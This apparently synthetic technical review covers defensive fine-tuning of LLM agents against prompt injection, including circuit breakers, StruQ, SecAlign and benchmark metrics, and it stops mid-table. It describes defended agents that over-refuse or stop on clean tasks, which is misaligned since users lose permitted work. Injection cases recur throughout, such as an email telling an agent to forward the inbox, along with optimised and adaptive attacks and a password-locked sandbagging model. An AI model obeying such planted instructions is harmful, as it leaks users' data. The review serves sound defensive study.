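# Defensive fine-tuning against prompt injection: telling restored capability from robustness

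## Prompt injection and what a defended agent should do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model carries them out as if its user had given them. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models with tools that let them search a mailbox, open web pages, run code or pay a bill. Strangers write much of the text that these tools return. Researchers call an instruction that an outsider plants in such text an indirect prompt injection, or injection for short. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by its source, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

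Such attacks happen outside the laboratory. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker opened a GitHub issue with a specially crafted title, and a coding agent read the title and executed the attacker's code. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT, disguised as routine office correspondence, that worked half the time in testing with one user request.

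One response is defensive fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a finished model on conversations that contain injections, so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. The model is "undefended" before this training and "defended" after it. Defended models often do well in tests, but their scores are hard to interpret because an agent that ignores the attacker can get the same score as one that has stopped working.

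### The agent loop

An agent's run begins with two texts that the attacker cannot change: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. The model also sees a menu of tools. It then writes some text and usually a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the tool's output to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again before it takes the next step. The run ends when the model answers without calling a tool. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context that the model sees before step *t* as

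$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1})$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *t_u* the user's task, and *a* and *o* the model's actions and the tool outputs so far. Only the outputs *o* come from outside. An injection changes one of them, and since every later context contains all the earlier outputs, the attacker's text stays in front of the model for the rest of the run.

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the password of an online account without further help. The agent calls the password tool, which reports that it has emailed a confirmation code. The agent searches the inbox, finds the code, and enters it to finish the change. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind to study defended agents. Now suppose an attacker has sent the user an email telling any agent that reads it to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the agent's search returns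 this email along with the one containing the code. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar threat to Google's Gemini models, in which an email causes the model to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. The conversation without the attacker's text is the clean context, and the same conversation with it is the injected context.

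### Why refusing is not enough

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request is harmful, so a model that refuses has done what the developer wanted. In the password example, the user is innocent. If the agent refuses, the mail stays private but the old password isn't changed, so the attacker has sabotaged the user's work with one email. According to He and colleagues, the agent has to ignore the injected instruction while still using the harmless data around it.

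Training a model against harmful content does not give it this ability. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because the instruction looks legitimate to the model. Forwarding email is an ordinary task, so this request is wrong only because of who made it.

A blanket rule against following instructions in tool outputs fails too, because the password tool's own message is an instruction to fetch a code and enter it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) therefore defines an injection by authority rather than wording. Planted content is an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The password service may decide which code the agent has to enter, but a stranger may not decide where the user's mail goes. This definition also covers attacks that contain no command and only tamper with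 a fact the agent relies on. Chen and colleagues define the problem more narrowly. They assume that the agent has been told which inputs to trust, and they leave out cases where it must follow instructions in untrusted data. Under their definition, a model that never acts on untrusted text behaves correctly, but it will fail at the password change unless the developer has marked the password tool as trusted.

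Dhouib and colleagues define the goal as making the defended model behave in the injected context as the undefended model does in the clean one. The defended model must therefore ignore the attacker's passage but still respond to the rest of the tool output. The goal is modest in that the defended model inherits the undefended model's mistakes. If the undefended agent mishandled password changes, a perfectly defended copy will too.

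### Trusted and untrusted text

The model receives the whole conversation as one long string. A chat template, a fixed formatting rule, wraps each message in markers that name its role. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the roles from most to least trusted as system, developer, user and tool. Some developers put untrusted data in the existing tool role, while Chen and colleagues give it a separate "input" role. A software library assembles the string. If the library is well written, it stops text inside an untrusted message from closing that message and opening a trusted one, but an attacker can still imitate the look of a trusted message.

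The markers dependably record where text came from, but how much weight the model gives them depends on training, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that text in the style of a model's own reasoning registered as reasoning even when the markers assigned it to the user. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a small study of a few common tasks, found no sign that moving untrusted text into the tool role helped current models, and often it made results worse. The paper attributes this to a role having to convey both the source of a text and how far to trust it. The password example has the same problem, because the service's message and the stranger's email both reach the model as tool output.

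Fine-tuning can make a model much less likely to obey injected instructions, but it cannot forbid an action. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such training as an attempt to overlay the ideas of instruction and data on a technology that does not inherently distinguish them. Filters outside the model try to catch the injection before the model reads it, but OpenAI reports that they usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie. Restrictions on actions hold even when the attacker has deceived the model. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user. But restrictions are blunt. In *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment for testing agents, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the agent choose its tools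 before it read any untrusted data. This cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of their test cases the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Researchers disagree about how much protection training the model can provide. OpenAI wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training insufficient by itself, whereas *SecOPD* (2026) claims that a good training recipe can give "significant and generalizable security".

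### What the scores count

Evaluations of defended agents use three measures. Benign utility (U) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack (U_atk) is the share it completes when an injection is present. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches their goal. In the password example, a program would check at the end of the run whether the simulated account's password had changed and whether any mail had left the simulated mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues prefer such programs to a language model judge, since an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

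U_atk and ASR are not opposites, because an agent can change the password for the user and also forward the inbox for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", which excludes such a run. Dhouib and colleagues count every attacked run that completes the user's task, so the same run would raise both numbers. On the AgentDojo tasks, they report a U_atk of 64.0% and an ASR of 39.5% for an undefended 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These add up to 103.5%, so at least 3.5% of the runs completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

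An ASR also depends on how hard the attacker tried. In a static attack, the attacker writes the injection without reference to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries an injection, observes the model's response and revises. (He et al. note that machine-learning papers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who merely knows what the defence is.) Since an adaptive attacker gets many attempts, some studies report ASR@k, which counts a case as broken if any of *k* attempts succeeds. Meta-SecAlign, a family of defended models, had single-digit ASRs in its developers' static tests, but Chen et al. reported an ASR above 95% under the strongest adaptive attacks.

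### How an attack can fail

If the inbox stays private, the attack counts as failed in the ASR, but the user would regard some of the runs counted this way very differently from others. In the ideal run, the agent enters the code, changes the password and ignores the stranger.

The agent may instead abandon the task by refusing, stopping without explanation, or handing the job back to the user. He et al. trace this habit to rewards that give a whole run a single score. Such a score does not identify the step that went wrong, so an agent can learn to give up whenever a tool output looks suspicious. It can also give up when there is no attack. Dhouib et al. show a defended agent that, in a clean context, stopped to ask the user for the confirmation code despite instructions to finish alone. Runs can also end early for reasons outside the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections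 against agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of only 3.2% because a cost cap cut its runs short, and the paper warns that the figure "should not be read as robustness".

A model can also break down and produce garbled text, or a tool call that no software can execute. Either failure leaves the inbox safe and the password unchanged. Some defensive training is designed to cause this breakdown whenever the model begins a harmful output.

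Suppression is harder to notice. The agent avoids the injected instruction by discarding the text that contains it. This does no harm if the agent skips only the stranger's email. But the inbox search returned both emails in a single output, so an agent that discards the whole output also loses the code. Tests can detect this only if they place needed information next to the injection.

Finally, an attack may fail because the model lacks the skill to carry it out, as when the agent tries to forward the inbox but gets the tool call wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injection. One of their attacks told GPT-4o to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details. It never succeeded, since the model often managed only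 one of the two. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking this inability for security. Presumably the protection would disappear as soon as the model improved.

### Resistance or better tool use

Reporting U_atk next to the ASR exposes much of this. Dhouib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, a filter that screens untrusted text, on the same Gemma model. The filter stopped many attacks, lowering the ASR from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also stopped a good deal of the user's work, lowering U_atk from 64.0% to 42.9%.

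A rise in U_atk may mean that the defended model has become less sensitive to the attacker, or that fine-tuning has made it better at using tools in general, in which case it would finish more tasks with or without an injection. The second explanation is plausible because the training data can consist of long, successful tool-using runs. After Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma with their own method, its score on WorkBench, a set of office tasks with no injections, rose from 55.9 to 61.5. They suspect that practice on similar multi-step tasks explains the gain, though they did not isolate the cause. An earlier defence, SecAlign++, raised the same score to 66.0 but lowered the model's benign utility on AgentDojo from 84.5% to 77.3%, so a gain in tool use on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

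With their own method, U_atk on AgentDojo rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. Better tool use is a poor explanation for the rise, since benign utility fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. The 16.5-point gain is better described as restored capability, because the defended model completes user tasks that the undefended model failed under the same injections. Robustness is the stronger claim that the attacker's text doesn't affect the model's behaviour, even when the attack is unlike anything in training. The attacks behind these figures were all static, so the figures don't establish robustness.

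## Training that makes the harmful continuation break down

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make that answer unavailable. They trained models so that their internal processing is diverted once a harmful output begins, whatever prompt led to it. They call this mechanism a circuit breaker and its training loss representation rerouting. They built it against jailbreaks, but it is the clearest example of a defence that stops an attack by breaking the model's output.

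### The loss

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each vector has 4,096 numbers. Rerouting compares these vectors, called representations, between two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training.

Zou and colleagues used two sets of training data. The harmful set contains harmful requests and compliant answers, which they generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that models tend to refuse by mistake. Because Llama 3 already refuses many harmful requests, they made two changes to its training data. They removed the request from harmful examples and kept the answer, so that training would reach the states the model enters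 after its refusal has failed. This lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set to keep training from weakening the model's refusals.

At step *t* of *T*, training draws a harmful example $x_s$ and a retain example $x_r$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{t}{2T}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),\,h_\theta(x_s))\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\tfrac{t}{2T}\,\big\lVert h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

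where $h_0$ gives the representations in the frozen copy and $h_\theta$ those in the copy under training.

The rerouting term, on the left, uses the cosine of the angle between the two copies' vectors for the same harmful text. The copies start out identical, so the cosine starts at 1. It falls as the trained copy's vectors turn away and reaches 0 at a right angle. The ReLU function replaces negative values with 0, so turning further doesn't reduce the term. The retain term, on the right, is the distance between the two copies' vectors for the same benign text, so it penalises any change there.

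The weights shift during training. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and *T* to 150, so the rerouting term starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain term with almost 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The early steps mostly disrupt the harmful representations, and the later ones give more weight to keeping the benign ones in place.

The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on matrices in layers 0 to 20, leaving the original weights unchanged. On harmful examples, the loss covers the user's words as well as the answer. The procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

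The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Any direction at a right angle to the original satisfies the rerouting term, and a 4,096-dimensional space has many such directions. The later layers then have to process vectors that probably resemble nothing they learned to handle. Zou and colleagues mention that one could steer harmful states towards a refusal or an end-of-text token, but they left this to future work.

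### What the model writes

When the attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the representations in the defended Llama 3 diverged, starting at layer 10, before the model had written anything. In another test, the researchers disguised a key word, and a defended Mistral model began to answer, then switched to what they call "meaningless outputs".

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of this breakdown. When asked for a blog post promoting self-harm, the defended Llama 3 began with an ungrammatical sentence, repeated a few adverbs, produced stray brackets and punctuation, and then repeated one character code over and over. The same model answered four other harmful requests with short, polite refusals.

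A narrow score can miss this damage. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied a model with circuit breakers that hid its abilities unless it received a password. The researchers altered the model's internal states to restore these abilities. When scored only on its answers, the model recovered at least 89% of its abilities. But when it wrote freely, its text scored 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 with the password, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

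### The agent experiment and later attacks

On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, rerouting cut Llama 3's average ASR from 38.1% to 3.8%. Its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. But the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%, in a test that used refusal phrases and signs of garbled text to detect refusals.

Zou and colleagues then extended the method to agents. They added harmful tool calls to the harmful set and ordinary ones to the retain set, and tested Llama 3 on 100 requests for harmful actions such as fraud and harassment. Each request came with the definition of a tool that could carry it out. In a harder version, the model had to begin its reply with the tool's name. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model complied.

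| | Undefended | With a safety prompt | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful request | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Complied when forced to begin a call | 82% | 78% | 14% |
| Score on ordinary tool calls | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

This was a good result in 2024, but it isn't evidence about prompt injection, because the harmful request comes from the user and there is no benign task to finish. In the paper's sample request, the user wants an email telling someone they have won a $10 million lottery, and the fraud is visible in the text of the email.

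Later work found that the defence was strong against attacks prepared without it in mind but weak against attackers who adapted to it. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model to generate nonsense suffixes for jailbreak prompts. The suffixes were optimised against the undefended Llama 2, and they broke the defended version on none of the 100 requests in one test set and 10 of the 520 in another. The developers suspect that the successful suffixes produced internal states that the harmful set had not covered.

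*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate by altering the model's input vectors directly. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for Llama 3 and 15.7% for Mistral under their own version of this attack. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider who can only write an email cannot use it. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reached 100% on HarmBench, using reinforcement learning to search for successful attacks.

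The defence also weakens when an attacker combines methods. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested attackers who control the format that the model's output must follow. Rerouting cut the success rate of one such attack from 84% to 32%, and of a jailbreak in the prompt from 82% to 6%. When the two attacks were combined, they succeeded 78% of the time against the defended model. Someone planting an injection normally can't control the output format, so this result matters less for agents.

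Bullwinkel and colleagues' work is more relevant. They used Crescendo, a jailbreak that approaches a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the undefended Llama 3 and 54.2% against the defended one. To find out why, they trained a classifier to tell harmful from benign text using the defended model's representations, and it was 99.9% accurate on single exchanges. They then ran it on five harmful answers that Crescendo had produced. As they included more of the preceding conversation, it tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The innocent context made the representations of the same answers look benign, though Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the classifier may be picking up some difference other than harmfulness. The same could happen with prompt injection, because an injected action also appears in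 the middle of ordinary work, and its text is often harmless to begin with.

### Why injection is a poor fit

Zou and colleagues say their method targets content a model should never produce, and they give image classification as a case it doesn't cover. An attacker may want the wrong label, but no label is harmful in itself, so there is no harmful content to reroute. The same is true of many injected tool calls. In AgentDojo, for example, Debenedetti and colleagues include an attack that has the agent email the user's Facebook security code to the attacker. As with the forwarded inbox, sending the email is wrong only because of who requested it.

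Suppose a developer includes calls that forward mail in the harmful set. Users also forward mail, so similar calls belong in the retain set. The rerouting term then pushes the calls' representations away while the retain term holds them in place. The two terms can avoid conflict because a token's representation depends on everything before it. The developer could put calls that follow an injection in the harmful set and calls that follow a user's request in the retain set. This would work only if the model represented the calls differently depending on who asked for the action.

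There is some evidence that a model's representations contain something like "treat this as an instruction", which a rerouting loss might be able to use. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared cases in which a model followed an injected instruction with cases in which it didn't, and derived from them a direction in the model's representations. Subtracting this direction from every token of tool output lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models. Unlike rerouting, this method leaves the weights unchanged and is meant to let the agent continue with the user's task.

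Rerouting looks less promising against attacks that keep the user's chosen tool and change only one of its arguments, such as the account number in a payment. Russinovich trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's representations whether such an attack would succeed. They did no better than chance before the model began its reply, and succeeded only while it was writing the changed argument. Rerouting also acts during writing, so this result doesn't rule it out. But steering the model during writing brought no detectable benefit. The attack succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with the extra steering and 5 of 65 without it.

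No published study appears to have run a rerouted model on an injection benchmark and reported its U_atk. Russinovich compares many defences on AgentDojo but mentions circuit breakers only as related work. The defended Llama 3 is public, so the experiment would be easy to run. It might reveal little about lost usefulness, though, because Russinovich found that the similar Llama 3.1 model completes only about a quarter of AgentDojo tasks without any attack.

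### A broken call in the agent loop

Without a direct measurement, one can only trace what would happen. In the password example, the agent searches the inbox and gets both the confirmation code and the stranger's email. It then starts to write a call that forwards the inbox. If the circuit breaker works, the agent's software has to interpret garbled text.

*ASA* (2026), a study of tool calling, counts a tool call only if the software finds the marker that opens it, the rest is readable, and the arguments fit the tool's definition. If the text breaks down before the marker, the software finds no call. A simple agent loop then ends, and the user receives nonsense as the final answer. If the text breaks down after the marker, the call fails, and the software may return an error and let the model try again. The stranger's email is still in the context, so the model can keep failing in the same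 way until the run hits its step limit. In systems that force the model to write in a valid format, the result could be a well-formed call with meaningless arguments.

Agents can sometimes recover from a malformed action by retrying. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested other defences on 97 AgentDojo tasks, adding attack-like phrases to some tool outputs but no real attacks. One defence, StruQ, trains a model to use delimiters to separate instructions from data. With StruQ, the first action was malformed in 69.1% of runs on Llama 3 and 71.1% on Mistral, compared with 2.1% for the undefended models. These failures occurred before the agent had read any tool output. Li and Zhao argue that such failures trap the agent in loops it cannot escape. Completion fell from 50.5% to 14.4% on Mistral, but only from 86.6% to 80.4% on Llama 3, so most Llama 3 runs that began with a malformed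 action still reached an end.

It is unclear how many of those runs did what the user wanted. The completion and timeout rates add up to 100% in every row of the results, so "completed" may mean only that the run ended before its ten-step limit. Recovery is probably also harder when the context contains a real injection.

Many tests record only whether the attack succeeded, so they count it as failed whether the model breaks down or continues the user's task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test by Gray Swan, the company where Zou and several of his co-authors worked. The test replays 85 recorded agent runs from the point of injection and gives the attacker an objective that takes a single turn. The attack succeeds if the model accomplishes that objective, so a model that always replied with gibberish would get a perfect score.

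Counting refusals separately helps but misses other failures. In *INFUSE*, Qwen3-4B refused in only 0.2% of runs, yet its task completion fell from 65.0% to 49.8% when injections were present. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) sorts an agent's actions more finely, into unsafe calls that ran, other calls that ran, replies without a call, and failures of the tool, the parsing or the budget. A circuit breaker that works by garbling calls would increase the last group. U_atk is still necessary because an agent can fail at one step and finish the task later.

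### Stopping on purpose

A developer can also train the agent to refuse or stop when it detects an attack, or have separate software stop it. Zou and colleagues tested a version of this by training a small classifier on the model's representations and replacing the reply with a refusal if the classifier flagged any token as harmful. Over five attack settings, the better of their two classifiers lowered Llama 3's average ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting lowered it to 3.1%. The attackers in this test didn't know about the classifier, which would probably do worse against attackers who did.

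For an agent, a clear message may be worth those few percentage points. The user learns that the password hasn't changed, and the software can end the run instead of retrying. This works only if the software treats the refusal as final. Li and Zhao also tested SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer answering the user's task over obeying the injection. With no attack present, Mistral trained with SecAlign refused to act at the first step in 46.4% of runs. The agent software treated refusals as errors to retry, and 99% of the runs timed out.

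The larger objection is that a clean stop loses the user's task just as a garbled one does. Russinovich tested PIGuard, a filter that screens tool outputs for injections, on the model gpt-oss-20b. Attack success fell from 48.3% to 1.1%, but U_atk fell from 55.1% to 10.6%, so the user would have got far more done with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller loss with a detector on GPT-4o, where U_atk fell from 60.9% to 32.0%. Russinovich rejects any defence whose zero ASR is "purchased by refusing to act", and requires that a defended agent fail to act no more often under attack than without one.

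That is a sensible default, but sometimes the agent is right to stop. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The injection replaces the details of the bill, so the agent can't know whom to pay or how much. It should stop and tell the user, even though the benchmark will count the task as failed. So some of the U_atk that a defended agent loses on such tasks is not the defence's fault.

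Stopping is also right when a mistake would be irreversible and the agent can't verify what it has read. In Russinovich's banking tasks, the most successful attack was a false item on a bill. It contained no instruction that the agent could have ignored, and the user had told the agent to pay the bill. If there is a 1% chance that a $5,000 payment will go to a thief, the expected loss is $50, and asking the user to confirm the payee will usually cost less. The agent has to ask before it pays and tell the user what it has done and what remains. Garbled text might prevent the payment, but the user wouldn't learn any of this from it.

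The same reasoning doesn't justify stopping at every suspicious email. If the agent is only summarising an inbox, or has a code it can safely enter, it should ignore the stranger's instruction and finish the job. Rerouting cannot teach it to do this, because the rerouting loss doesn't specify how to finish the job.

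## Training the model to prefer the user's task

A developer can train the model to answer the user's request despite an injection, instead of breaking the harmful answer. Each training example pairs an injected input with the right answer to that request. Sizhe Chen, the first author of SecPO, led earlier work at UC Berkeley and Meta that developed this idea in three steps. StruQ trains on the right answer alone, SecAlign adds a wrong answer to avoid, and SecAlign++ fixes a serious loss of usefulness that SecAlign caused in agents.

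### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ*, short for "structured queries" (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), applies an old solution from database security to language models. A database that receives commands and user input in a single string can execute the input as a command, and programmers solved this by passing the two separately. In StruQ, the application supplies the trusted prompt and the untrusted data as two inputs, and a program called the front end joins them.

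The front end marks the prompt part and the data part with reserved tokens that appear nowhere else. It repeatedly deletes any text in the data that would become one of these tokens until none remains, so an attacker can only imitate them. The model still has to learn that the markers mean it should follow instructions in the prompt part and treat everything in the data part as material to work on.

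The researchers used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers in which some instructions come with a piece of data. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they put a fake answer and imitation markers before the added instruction, as if the first task were already finished. They added nothing to examples that had no data. The target was always the answer to the original prompt. Because the injected instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, the model can't tell from the wording which to ignore and has to go by position.

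The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input, including any injection, and $y_w$ is the answer to the user's task. The loss falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. In the password example, *x* would contain the user's request and the inbox search with both emails, and $y_w$ would be the tool call that enters the confirmation code.

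The response a model is trained to give affects both its usefulness and its security. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to reply to fake markers with a fixed rejection message. The model began to reject clean inputs as well, and it scored 60.3% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The undefended model scored 67.2%. The best attack also worked more often, succeeding 70% of the time compared with 41% against the undefended model. Training the model to answer the user's task instead, using examples of both kinds of injection, gave a score of 66.0% and stopped every attack in the same test.

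The researchers then tested the full system on 208 prompts, using an injection that told the model to print a fixed word. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against the defended Llama-7B and Mistral-7B models. Attacks that searched for a good injection succeeded more often. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes injections and revises them over about 100 queries. TAP succeeded 9% of the time against Llama and 36% against Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's internals to search for a nonsense suffix, succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. The defense hardly changed the models' usefulness. AlpacaEval scores went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

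### What supervised training leaves out

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces StruQ's weakness against these stronger attacks to its loss, which trains the model on good answers but never shows it bad ones. The lack of bad examples matters little for an image classifier with ten labels, because raising the probability of the right label nearly forces the wrong ones down. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens. Raising the probability of one lowers the total probability of the others, but StruQ's loss doesn't require that probability to come from the answers that obey the attacker.

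The researchers checked this by measuring the probability that a defended Llama-7B assigned to the answer the attacker wanted. The average log-probability was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign. Even −140 is a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶¹, so in practice neither model would write that exact answer. SecAlign's lower figure matters only if the reduction extends to the many other ways of obeying the same injection, and attack tests are better evidence of whether it does.

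### A preference triple and the DPO loss

SecAlign trains on triples, each with an injected input, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. A triple for the password example would look like this:

| Part of the triple | Content |
|---|---|
| Injected input, $x$ | The user's request to change the password, and an inbox search that returned the confirmation code and the stranger's email |
| Preferred answer, $y_w$ | A tool call that enters the code |
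| Rejected answer, $y_l$ | A tool call that forwards the inbox to the stranger |

The real training examples are simpler and involve no tools. In one, the user wants a function that determines whether a number is prime, and the injected question is whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one is a sentence about dinosaurs. Both answers are already in Alpaca, so a short script can build the dataset without human labelling. In 90% of the examples, the script adds the injected instruction to the end of the data. In the rest, it also adds a fake answer and markers, as in StruQ.

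The simplest loss for such a triple would be $\log p(y_l \mid x) - \log p(y_w \mid x)$, which rewards the model for making the rejected answer less likely and the preferred one more likely. Chen and colleagues avoided it because earlier work found that it leads to overfitting and incoherent text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on human preferences:

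$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the undefended model, called the reference. $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The margin *m* is β times the difference $\Delta(\text{preferred answer}) - \Delta(\text{rejected answer})$. σ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches 0 as the margin grows. SecAlign sets β to 0.1.

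At the start the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of entering the code by 5 and lowers that of forwarding the inbox by 15, the margin becomes 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

Each training step pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal weight. Chen and colleagues show in SecPO that the size of the step is proportional to σ(−*m*). This factor is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 once the margin *m* reaches 2, so triples with small margins get the largest updates. The reference is meant to keep the model from drifting too far and losing its general abilities, but SecPO criticizes it for also tying the model to a copy that obeys injections.

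### The original tests and what they counted

The SecAlign experiments compared both defences on models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The first two rows below give the highest ASR among three attacks that optimise the injection: GCG, AdvPrompter and NeuralExec. The other rows come from tests with fixed injections on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
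|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ASR, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Maximum ASR, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| SEP, ASR with injection at the end | 64.0% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| SEP, answer quality without attack | 50.0 | 18.9 | 46.6 |
| InjecAgent, ASR | 75.9% | 2.2% | 0% |

The fall from 45% to 8% is the best-known result, but it rests on a narrow test. The researchers used the same 208 prompts as in StruQ and the same instruction to print a fixed word, and counted an attack as successful only if the response began with that word. A model that answered the user and then printed the word would count as secure, as would one that returned an empty reply. In the StruQ paper, the researchers had looked for the word anywhere in the response and checked the matches by hand. The stricter rule suits GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes the response begin with the target. The comparison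 is informative because the rule applies equally to both defences, but a model with an 8% ASR on this test may obey more than 8% of optimised injections.

SEP, a benchmark of about 9,100 prompts, is a broader test because each prompt has its own injected task and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the attack succeeded. The same judge compares the quality of the defended model's answers with the undefended model's, on a scale where 50 means equal. StruQ blocked nearly every attack but scored only 18.9 for quality. Chen and colleagues attribute its low attack success rate to this loss of quality, since the model often responded to neither the injected instruction nor the user's. SecAlign let more attacks through but kept most of its usefulness.

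InjecAgent is closer to agent work. It gives the model the output of an API and checks whether the model then calls a malicious tool. SecAlign has an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can still do anything useful with the API output.

The researchers also asked the model to rewrite sentences that were themselves instructions, so dropping the instruction-like text would lose the content. In the first 50 outputs, which they checked by hand, the undefended Llama 3 treated the sentence as text to rewrite in 16% of cases and the SecAlign model did so in 52%. So SecAlign hadn't simply taught the model to skip commands. However, this task has only a single short piece of data, and a tool output that mixes a needed code with a stranger's email is harder.

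### Why SecAlign broke agents

The original SecAlign tests measured usefulness mostly on single questions. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the recipe to the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on agent tasks. Benign utility (U) on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The ASR was 0%, but the agent completed almost none of its user's tasks.

Part of the cause was that SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the system prompt contains several instructions and the user's request follows them. When a user asked the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, the defended model ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

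The improved recipe, SecAlign++, makes three changes. (The current version of the paper calls both the recipe and the models Meta-SecAlign.) It puts the injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of training examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% contain a fake answer, which has to come at the end.

The second change in SecAlign++ is that the undefended model writes both answers, replacing those in Alpaca. Alpaca's answers come from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and training on them pulls a newer model towards an outdated style. The undefended model answers the user's task without the injection to produce $y_w$, and the injected task alone to produce $y_l$. It doesn't need to resist injections for this, because the two tasks never appear together in its input.

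The third change adds an "input" role for untrusted text. With Llama 3, the original SecAlign put the trusted instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, which left no separate message for an agent's user. With the new role, the system prompt, the user's instructions and outside data each get their own message.

Chen and colleagues tested the first two changes separately on the 70B model. All the defended versions below used the new input role.

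| Source of training answers | Injection position | U | U_atk | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
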